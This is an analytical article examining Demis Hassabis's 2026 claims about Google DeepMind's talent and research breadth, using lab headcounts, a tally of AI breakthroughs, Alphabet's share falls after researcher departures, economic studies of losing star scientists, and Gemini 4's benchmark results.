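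But Hassabis spoke of "top talent", and most of these figures count everybody. For the few researchers whom every lab wants, the public record is short and unfavorable to Google. In 2026 four of its well-known researchers went to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zoph, who had already left OpenAI, came back. Others may have turned down Anthropic to stay at Google without telling anyone. The nearest thing to evidence on such choices is the 95% acceptance rate for Anthropic's job offers listed on SignalFire's website, but it doesn't show how many of the recipients also had an offer from Google.

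## Is Google's research bench the biggest and broadest?

Google DeepMind very likely works on a wider range of problems than any other frontier lab. It probably also has the most researchers, though its two main rivals are growing faster. Public headcounts don't show whether it leads "by far", because they cover all staff, including people who work in law, sales or product design.

### How many people each lab has

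| Organization | People | Date | Whom the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 5,600 | March 2025 | All staff, including product teams |
| Google DeepMind | 4,013 | March 2026 | All staff, by an outside estimate |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | All staff |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | September 2026 | All staff |
| Meta's Applied AI unit | about 6,500 | 2026 | Engineers and product managers |

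The higher number for Google DeepMind, 5,600 people, comes from The Information's September 2025 chart of the lab, which gives 2,500 for two years earlier. The March 2025 version already gave 5,600, so the figure was at least 15 months old when Hassabis spoke. If the lab grew by 10% a year after March 2025, it had about 6,300 people by June 2026. Some of its earlier growth came from reorganization. Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into the lab in late 2024, and the team behind AI Studio, a site for outside programmers, a few months later.

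Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives the lower number, which would make the lab smaller than OpenAI was in the same month. Revelio, a workforce data firm, probably misses people whose online profiles say only "Google". Its 2023 estimate of 1,917 is also about a quarter below The Information's, so the low 2026 count is more likely to reflect the same gap than a shrinking lab.

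British company accounts don't show how many people work for DeepMind in Britain, because other Alphabet companies formally employ them, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The accounts show only what those companies charge DeepMind for staff, which was £1.01 billion in 2024. That would pay for 4,000 people at £250,000 each, or about 440 at £2.3 million, the average cost per employee at OpenAI's British arm in 2025. The OpenAI figure comes from *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), which also reports that the arm averaged 110 people that year. Google DeepMind has about 1,200 in London, so "by far the biggest" is a fair description, at least in Britain.

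Not all of those 1,200 do what most people would call research. The unions' application for recognition in November covers roughly 1,000 British staff in product-focused roles, according to a WIRED report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Those roles presumably include many researchers who work on Gemini, which shows how hard it has become to separate research from product work.

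The figure of 4,500 employees for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) reports that the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carries the Reuters version, which attributes the plan to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not immediately verify it. If OpenAI was hiring on schedule, it had more than 5,500 employees when Hassabis spoke. DeepMind would have had to grow by about 23% a year since March 2025 to have 8,000 now, which its recent hiring makes doubtful.

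Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable, because the company had to report it in the filing for its stock market listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. If its growth rate was constant, it had around 4,000 in late June. On these estimates, DeepMind was about 50% larger than Anthropic at the time of the interview and only slightly larger than OpenAI.

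DeepMind's lead in researchers is probably wider than that. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople, lawyers and accountants, while DeepMind can leave much of that work to the rest of Google. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that each pay it at least $1 million a year, and some of its staff have to look after them. If half of DeepMind's 6,300 people were researchers but only a quarter of Anthropic's 4,000, DeepMind would have had about three times as many, and "by far" would be accurate. Those proportions are guesses, though, and if they were equal, "by far" would be an exaggeration.

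Meta is harder to compare. In August 2025 its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 Meta added the Applied AI unit to support its researchers, and New Market Pitch's *What is happening inside Meta's AI unit?* cites WIRED's count of about 6,500 people there. That unit alone may be larger than all of Google DeepMind, but it consists of engineers and product managers. A comparison that includes them should also include Google's AI engineers outside DeepMind and Google Research, a separate division with its own scientists.

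### What each lab works on

Breadth is easier to show than size. Between late March and mid-June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced work in about a dozen fields. It released a model that helps robots reason about the space around them, a speech translator, and a version of Genie that simulates real places using Street View. It also described a new way to train a model across distant computers and a randomized trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone.

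A news page is publicity, so it matters more whether specialists use the results, and in several fields they do. Google DeepMind says the US National Hurricane Center used its WeatherNext model to predict where Hurricane Melissa would strike Jamaica. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold. Anthropic, a direct competitor, trains models on Google's TPU chips.

Some of the breadth is less substantial than it appears. Six of the posts from May are about biologists using Co-Scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, to look for leads on subjects such as liver disease, aging and ALS, a disease of the nerves that control muscles. Outside biology teams run these projects using one general-purpose model, and any rival with an equally good language model could offer them something similar. AlphaFold, by contrast, took years of work by people who understood proteins, and Google has since moved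 many of them to other projects.

Anthropic has the narrowest program of the large labs. It built its business on one family of language models and left image and video generation to others. Its purchase of Coefficient Bio added only a handful of biology specialists. OpenAI has worked on images, video and speech, and in 2025 it announced a chip designed with Broadcom. None of its scientific tools is as widely used as AlphaFold. Google and OpenAI are closer in mathematics, where models from both reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

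Meta comes closest to Google in the range of its research. Its long-term research group, FAIR, has published widely used software for picking out objects in images, and models that learn from video to predict what will happen next. But Meta has been less willing than Google to keep such work going. It broke up its protein team in 2023, and some members founded EvolutionaryScale to continue the work. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and the best-known advocate of learning from video, left around the end of 2025 to start his own company.

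Counting papers at the main conferences would be a poor way to rank these labs. Google would almost certainly beat OpenAI and Anthropic, but partly because those two publish much of their research as blog posts and technical reports, which the count would leave out. All three labs hold back the methods that would most help a competitor. Google's six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers affects the work closest to Gemini, so a count would give too much weight to its less commercial research. Many papers also list the affiliation only as "Google", which could mean DeepMind or Google Research.

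### Did 90% of the breakthroughs come from Google?

A few minutes before the question about talent, Hassabis told Albergotti that "maybe 90% or plus" of the last decade's big breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from Google Brain or DeepMind. He gave transformers, AlphaGo and reinforcement learning as examples. He attributed this to Google having the broadest and deepest research bench.

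Any such percentage depends on the list. These are 13 advances that a history of modern AI would probably include.

| Advance | Year | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a deep network that recognized images far better than earlier programs | 2012 | University of Toronto |
| Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games | 2013 | DeepMind |
| Attention, first used for translation | 2014 | University of Montreal |
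| Residual networks, whose shortcuts between layers make very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | DeepMind |
| The transformer | 2017 | Google |
| Training a network on human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind together |
| GPT models, which learn general skills by predicting huge amounts of text | 2018–2020 | OpenAI |
| Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step | 2015–2020 | Mainly Stanford and Berkeley |
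| AlphaFold2 | 2020 | DeepMind |
| A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text | 2022 | DeepMind |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its steps | 2022 | Google Brain |
| Reasoning models, trained to work through problems before answering | 2024 | OpenAI |

With half a point for the shared entry, Google and DeepMind get 6.5 out of 13, or 50%. Limiting the list to Hassabis's period helps his case by excluding AlexNet, attention and residual networks, though it also excludes DeepMind's Atari work. If diffusion models are counted from 2020, when they began to produce good images, nine entries remain and Google's share rises to 61%, far above any other organization's.

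One estimate almost exactly matches Hassabis's number. Gundlach and colleagues attributed about nine-tenths of the savings in computing power that they could reconstruct to the transformer and DeepMind's 2022 rule, both of which came from Google. Their method gives most weight to the few changes that saved the most. It covers only the efficiency of training language models, so it leaves out work on images, human preferences and reasoning. DeepMind's rule also partly corrected one that OpenAI had published in 2020.

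GPT is the entry that most weakens the 90% claim. The chatbot industry depends on the discovery that a transformer trained on more text learns translation, arithmetic and programming without being built for any of them. A defender of Google could point out that GPT changed little in the transformer's design, but OpenAI had the conviction to fund the experiment when Google had the same design and more computers.

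Old inventions are in any case poor evidence about a present bench, because inventors leave. The transformer paper had eight authors, and by the end of 2023 all of them had left Google:

- Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, and Parmar later joined Anthropic.
- Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI.
- Aidan Gomez, an intern when he worked on the paper, co-founded Cohere.
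- Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.
- Jakob Uszkoreit started Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines.
- Illia Polosukhin co-founded the company that became NEAR, a blockchain project.
- Noam Shazeer came back in 2024 but is now at OpenAI.

Google therefore appears to employ none of the people who wrote its most important AI paper. Arthur Mensch, a lead author on the paper that set out the 2022 rule, left and co-founded Mistral AI, but another lead author, Sebastian Borgeaud, stayed and helped lead the pretraining of Gemini 3. People like Borgeaud are better evidence of how good the bench is now than the paper itself.

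### Many bets or one

Hassabis told Albergotti that his lab's approach was always to "bet on multiple things and push them as hard as possible". The transformer is a good argument for this approach. Its inventors were mostly trying to improve translation, and few people in 2017 would have expected translation research to lead to software that writes programs.

Running many projects can also improve a lab's odds of a breakthrough. Ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough have a 65% chance of producing at least one, which is better than putting everything into a single project with a 50% chance. But this assumes that dividing the money and chips does little harm to each project. If it cuts each project's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one breakthrough falls to 40%, and the single project is better. Google can afford more projects than most companies because,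 as Axios points out, it has its own chips and highly profitable products. It still had to merge its two labs in 2023 because it could not supply both with enough computing power.

The transformer also supports the other side of the argument. Google's broad research produced it, but OpenAI got further with it by concentrating on making it bigger. A lab with many projects needs someone to notice when one is starting to succeed and quickly move people to it. Google's critics say it failed at this again with coding.

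They have commercial evidence. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, mainly because of business customers and Claude Code. Futurum warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that deduct partners' shares first. However, accounting can't explain growth on that scale.

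A deeper objection to Google's strategy is that a model that can program may speed up research in every other field too. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic is making the same bet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

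If they succeed, the size of a research bench will matter much less. A lab with 1,000 researchers and excellent software assistants could run more experiments than one with 3,000 researchers and mediocre assistants, provided it had the chips. It could later expand into video or biology with much of the work automated. That hasn't happened yet. OpenAI says its people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest. Software also can't speed up a months-long experiment on cells as easily as it can a test on a small language model.

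Google is also working on coding. In May it announced a new version of Antigravity, its tool for programmers, and described uses of AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. In an August memo to staff quoted by Axios, Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". A lab with one main product can do that more easily than a lab working in a dozen fields.

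But concentration is also risky. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's and its quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 45%. That would be fast growth for most companies, but Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and has little else to sell if customers prefer another company's model. Google could fall behind in coding for a year and still pay for its research out of search advertising. Breadth is therefore useful as insurance, which is a more modest benefit than finding the breakthroughs first, as Hassabis claimed.

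## How much does a lab lose when a leading researcher leaves?

On Monday, June 22, 2026, the first trading day after John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic, Alphabet's shares fell as much as 7% and closed down 5.08%. Investors cut the company's value by $225 billion, its largest one-day loss in dollars up to then, according to Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*. Studies of scientists and other stars also find real losses when one of them leaves, but those losses are far too small to explain a drop of that size.

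### How much of the June fall was about Google?

An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the whole market's movement doesn't explain, and the simplest way to find it is to subtract the market's change from the share's. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.37% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). Alphabet fell 5.08%, so its abnormal return was about −4.7%. Its total loss of $225 billion implies that it was worth about $4.43 trillion beforehand, so the abnormal part of the loss was $209 billion.

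A more careful version multiplies the market's change by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share price usually responds to the market. This makes little difference here, because even with a beta of 1.5, the market would account for a fall of less than 0.6%.

The choice of comparison matters more, because the largest technology companies did badly on June 22 while seven of the index's eleven sectors rose. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) reported around midday that Amazon was down 4.8% and Meta and Microsoft about 3% each. Alphabet was down 6% at that point.

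| Compared with | Its change | Alphabet's abnormal return | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, at the close | −0.37% | −4.7% | $209 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite, at the close | −1.32% | −3.8% | $167 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, at midday | about −3.6% | about −2.4% | $106 billion |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because those three companies are also spending heavily on AI. David Wagner, a fund manager, told Reuters that the day's fall was mostly a sector-wide pullback over that spending. Quartz (2026) also cites pressure from an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the AI market increasingly commoditized.

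Some of the remainder was also unrelated to researchers. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) noted that a California court had refused Google and YouTube a new trial in a case about addictive design. Alphabet also owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, whose shares fell 16.43%. If SpaceX was worth $2 trillion before the fall, Alphabet's stake lost about $16 billion.

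Subtracting the SpaceX loss from the lowest estimate leaves $90 billion, still 33 times the $2.7 billion Google reportedly paid in 2024 to bring Noam Shazeer back.

### Two people, or a warning about Gemini?

Investors probably didn't think the two men's work was worth $90 billion. The Character.AI deal valued Shazeer and his team at no more than $2.7 billion, and investors valued David Silver's new company at about $4 billion before adding their cash. Each sum is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's value. Shares like Alphabet's often move 1% in a day for no obvious reason, so a fall that reflected only the loss of the researchers' work would have been too small to notice.

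The timing also suggests that investors saw a second exit in three days as a pattern. Shazeer announced his move on Wednesday, June 17, and investors had all of Thursday's session to react. American markets were closed on Friday for a public holiday. The only new departure on Monday was Jumper's, yet it was Shazeer who had been running Gemini.

A pattern of departures can greatly reduce Alphabet's value if it changes investors' minds about Google's models. Suppose Alphabet would be worth $1 trillion more with a leading model than with a mediocre one. If the departures lower investors' estimate of Google's chance of leading from 50% to 40%, they justify a $100 billion drop in Alphabet's value. Shazeer knew how Google's unreleased models were doing and investors did not, so they might well have learned something from his choice of OpenAI.

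Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the exits raised the concern that Google was losing the war for talent at the frontier. Kim reports that Luria also thought the exits could signal a further loss of Google's competitive edge. Dan Ives of Wedbush was blunter about Jumper's departure, telling investors there was "no way to sugarcoat it".

*Alphabet*, a note from the investment research firm Morningstar, called the fall a buying opportunity. It kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share, about 24% above that Monday's closing price, because Google still had its chips, data centers and products. It added that Google sells computing power to Anthropic, so it earns money even when a competitor's model wins. This is a good argument for owning the shares but a poor defense of the lab, because it would hold just as well if Gemini fell behind.

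The investment site Motley Fool, which Kim also cites, thought the loss was hard to justify over two people leaving. It suggested that higher pay could explain both moves. If so, the exits reveal much less about Gemini. Investors couldn't tell which explanation was right, and it was reasonable for the price to fall on a moderate chance of bad news.

Investors seem to have changed their minds fairly quickly. Alphabet's shares rose 2%, from about $368 before the June fall to $375 on August 4, while the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Most of the abnormal loss had therefore disappeared in six weeks. Alphabet also reported better results than expected in July, so the recovery doesn't prove that the first reaction was wrong.

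### The August fall

Alphabet's shares fell again on August 5, when Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. The cause is easier to identify here because Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded a sharp drop just after midday, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Dean was leaving. The shares fell as much as 5.4%, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026), and closed down 4.05%. Liu and Lü (2026), in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*, put the day's loss in market value at more than $180 billion.

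The S&P 500 fell only 0.2% that day (Newsday, 2026), which leaves Alphabet with an abnormal return of about −3.9%, or a loss of a little over $170 billion. SpaceX fell sharply again, but that can't explain much of Alphabet's drop. SpaceX's loss grew from about 8% at midday to nearly 14% at the close, while Alphabet's hardly changed, according to Briefing.com's closing update.

If investors had mainly feared that researchers would take Google's knowledge to competitors, the August fall should have been much smaller, because Google had invested in Discovery Loop, which was not selling a chatbot. Investors may instead have worried about who would run Gemini, especially as Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job the same day. It is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the fall was due to his change of role and how much to Dean's exit.

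Both falls were small compared with the one on October 29, when Alphabet lost 12%. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributes that drop, the largest since the company went public, to weak advertising sales and disappointing revenue. Alphabet's share price mostly reflects its advertising business, so it is a crude measure of what happens inside a research lab.

### What happens to the people left behind

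Economists have measured the loss more directly by following the colleagues of people who died. They use deaths because a sudden death is unrelated to how well the lab was doing. A star who quits may be leaving because the lab is already getting worse, in which case the departure didn't cause the lab's later problems.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career. They compared the scientists' co-authors with co-authors of similar stars who lived. After the death, co-authors published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for journal quality, and their output did not recover. Co-authors who worked on closely related questions lost the most, while sharing a campus with the star made little difference. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing everyday help or access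 to equipment.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 and found a larger effect among inventors. Eight years after an inventor died young, their co-inventors earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Most of these inventors were not stars. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become more useful to one another over years of working together, an advantage that even a famous replacement would lack at first.

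Losing a star can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 star scientists. The star's collaborators published less in the field afterward, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's approach. Google could benefit similarly if people with different ideas about training Gemini now get the chips to test them, though that is speculation.

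### What happens to the institution

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss of researchers. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and some departments lost many of their best people while others lost nobody. Waldinger found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in badly hit departments did not become less productive than those elsewhere, even when the colleagues they lost were outstanding.

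The departments themselves did suffer. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), and the effect lasted for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings reduced output by a quarter as much, and output later recovered. Losing stars was especially damaging because they attracted other good scientists.

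The two results are consistent because the remaining scientists worked as well as before, but the department lost the star's own work and the people who would have come to join the star. Google should recover much faster because it can recruit worldwide, which a German university under the Nazis could not. But if Google can't attract the next star, the worst effects will take years to appear.

There is also some evidence from universities whose AI professors left for industry between 2004 and 2018. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024) that students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money, most likely because they had learned less about AI. Google was one of the companies hiring such professors, and its own young researchers presumably learn from senior ones too.

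### When the star works for a competitor

Unlike a death, which deprives everyone of a scientist's knowledge, a move gives that knowledge to someone else, so the old employer can fall behind even if its own work doesn't suffer.

The new employer's gain depends on the move. Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria followed 1,052 star stock analysts at American investment banks for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004). Analysts who changed firms performed about 20% worse on average afterward, because much of their apparent talent had depended on the old firm's colleagues and systems. The hiring bank's shares fell 0.74% on average when it announced the hire, so investors evidently thought banks overpaid.

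The exceptions to this pattern are less comforting for Google. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda found no significant drop in performance among analysts who moved to a firm with better resources or took teammates with them. Those who moved between equally good firms recovered after two years. The departures from Google are the kinds of moves in which stars keep most of their value. OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as good as Google at building language models in June 2026, and Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were planning to join the same company as he was.

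Moves to start-ups may be worse for the old employer. In *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (2012), Benjamin Campbell, Martin Ganco and colleagues found that American law firms' performance suffered more when employees left to found a new firm than when they joined an established one, even after allowing for how good the employees were. Founders can take colleagues and clients with them. Dean's group can recruit Google's engineers but can't take its search users, and Google owns part of the new company, so the law-firm result probably overstates Google's loss.

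Employers occasionally gain when a researcher leaves. Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde found in *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015) that Danish firms patented more after a research worker left for another firm that held patents, probably because former colleagues kept exchanging ideas. But patents are public, and frontier labs keep their best methods secret, so Google is more likely to benefit this way from Discovery Loop, which it has agreed to work with, than from OpenAI.

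### Are the exits mainly a public-relations problem?

Albergotti argued in Semafor that such exits often hurt public relations more than operations, and that a handful of them did not justify a big market swing. The studies support his point about the market. If 200 people at Google worked closely with Shazeer and each now gets 8% less done, Google loses the work of 16 people. At a generous $5 million per person, that costs $80 million a year, or $800 million over a decade. Doubling the effect to match the study of inventors raises the ten-year cost to only $1.6 billion.

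Google also keeps the code, the trained models and the records of past experiments. The 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors, so no single person can be essential to every part of the work.

But this calculation probably understates what a technical leader does. The life scientists who lost a co-author were running many separate projects, so a bad choice affected only one project. A frontier lab uses much of its computing power on a single family of models, and a few poor decisions can waste months of the whole company's work, as happened at Meta with Behemoth. If Shazeer would have prevented one such mistake, he was worth far more to Google than 8% of his colleagues' time. Nobody can know in advance whether he would have, and the people who replace him may be just as good.

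Bad publicity from a run of famous exits can also make hiring harder. Waldinger's results suggest that good scientists go where other good scientists are. The exits also gave researchers a reason to suspect that Google had become content to match its competitors, which Kahn thought would put off the best of them.

Albergotti's view was more reasonable in June than it would have been in August. When he wrote, Gemini's two other technical leaders had not yet left, and they knew most of what Shazeer knew about the project. The studies of deaths mostly measure the loss of one person from a group that otherwise stays together, so they probably understate how much Google lost when all three left within seven weeks.

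## How did Google's AI fare after the departures?

Google's models improved a lot in the months after the departures. In June the company was about to miss the release date of its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it seems never to have released. In the fall it released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. One of them led an independent ranking for about 12 days, and by mid-November Google was third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. But large models take many months to build, so the people who left had probably done some of the work on Gemini 4.

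### The flagship that Google skipped

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series on May 19 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and released Gemini 3.5 Flash the same day. Flash models are small and cheap to run. Google normally sets its larger Pro models against the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company wrote in a blog post that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it the next month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

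Google missed that date and then another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August 10. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was rushing to fix the model's weak coding. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing Flash models. Shao (2026) noted in early September that it had released four in 106 days.

The small models did not keep Google near the front. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. That made Google sixth or seventh.

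Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not come out on September 30, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. The next three models, all released by mid-November, also belong to the Gemini 4 family. Google therefore seems to have skipped 3.5 Pro, though some of the work on it may have gone into Gemini 4.

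The June departures probably did not cause the original delay. Shazeer announced his move only 13 days before the end of June, and an engineer who spoke to Nolan said the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google paid too little attention to coding. If Jumper and Adler were both on the coding project, as Bloomberg reported, losing them may have made the later dates harder to meet. The delay may also have contributed to the departures, since employees told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated at being behind.

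Google therefore still had its most famous researchers when it fell behind. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, Gemini's technical leaders, did not prevent the mistake, though they may have argued against it. The engineer blamed the company's preoccupation with search and chat, which is a complaint about priorities rather than anyone's research.

### Hassabis hands over the lab

On August 5 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody there now has the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams.

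In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that his move away from the CEO role had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. He had gradually given Kavukcuoglu more of the daily work on Gemini because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred science.

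There is some support for this claim, though people close to a departing boss often say this sort of thing. In the note to staff that Google published, Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". The engineer who told Nolan about reporting lines moving away from Hassabis also supports the claim, and had no reason to flatter him.

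Staff in London were more worried about what would happen to the lab. Three engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing DeepMind into the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend and said many people were upset about losing Hassabis and some of their separate identity. Some employees pointed out to Axios that Hassabis had been a chief executive, while his successor is only a senior vice president. Another engineer thought the lab's poor results had sped up the absorption, because Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganization.

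Google denied that power was shifting to California and told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research. That may well be true of the research, but it is harder to accept for Gemini, since the person who runs it works at headquarters in Mountain View. If Kavukcuoglu had already been doing much of that job for a year, though, most of the shift happened before August, and the announcement formalized it.

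One executive was more hopeful, telling Albergotti that the change would speed up Google's AI. The executive said Hassabis was the public face of that work but had not been concentrating on the part that determines Google's standing in the race. Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the frontier in coding at the time. In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu promised a clear path for Gemini and said the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

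These accounts are mostly compatible. Hassabis could have wanted to leave the job, Google could have wanted someone more interested in products, and London could have lost influence as a result. The accounts differ mainly on whether London losing influence matters.

The change came six weeks after Hassabis told the audience in Cannes that Google wins its fair share of top talent. It makes his claim a little less reliable, because a chief executive who has been handing over Gemini for a year may know less than expected about who is joining and leaving the project. He could still be right about his lab's hiring, even if he wanted a different job. Albergotti, who interviewed him in Cannes, wrote in August that something had clearly shifted by the time they spoke in June. Albergotti found him uninterested in discussing Google's AI products, some of which were doing very well.

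The reorganization also affects anyone who relied on Hassabis's claim. Some researchers choose a lab for the person who runs it, and someone who joined DeepMind in June to work for Hassabis had a different boss by August. Albergotti thought the change could lead to more departures, as reorganizations often do.

### Four models in seven weeks

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on September 30. At first only selected users had access. On October 13 Google opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

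Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's last model of that class. The largest gain was on Google's weakest area, Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can finish tasks by typing commands into a computer. Argon completed 57% of the tasks, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or updated several of the tests in its index. Office work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the new score. About 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for labs to train models on. Argon did worse on this version, going from a tie with GPT-6 Astra in September to seven points behind it.

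Google announced its next model, Carbon, the following day.

| Date in 2026 | Google's best | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, second place |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks the model first on one index, the firm's Intelligence Index. Carbon had the best score on four of the index's nine tests, but it did not lead in coding or office work. On the firm's separate ranking of coding agents, it came second to Claude Opus 5.5, with 59 points to 62. A Gemini model had last topped the Intelligence Index in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *Gemini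 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

Carbon's one-point lead came from guessing less often than its rivals. One part of the index, worth 5% of the total, rewards a model for responding that it doesn't know instead of guessing. When Carbon lacked the right answer, it guessed 11% of the time, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time. If the firm simply subtracts that rate from 100, this part gave Carbon about two points more than either rival, and Opus 5.5 would have come first without it. It's reasonable to count this because not guessing is useful, but a lead that depends on such a small part of the index is not much evidence that Google had the most capable model.

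Carbon's lead was also short, lasting 12 days. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and that it scored 65. While Carbon was first, Google let only selected users try it, starting with cyber defenders (Levytam, 2026, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*). Google opened the model to the public on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), so most people could not use Carbon while it was the top model.

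Google released two more models in November. Hydrogen, released on November 12, is a fast, inexpensive model for everyday tasks. Neon followed on November 18 and scored 61, one point more than Carbon, whose score had risen by a point since October. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

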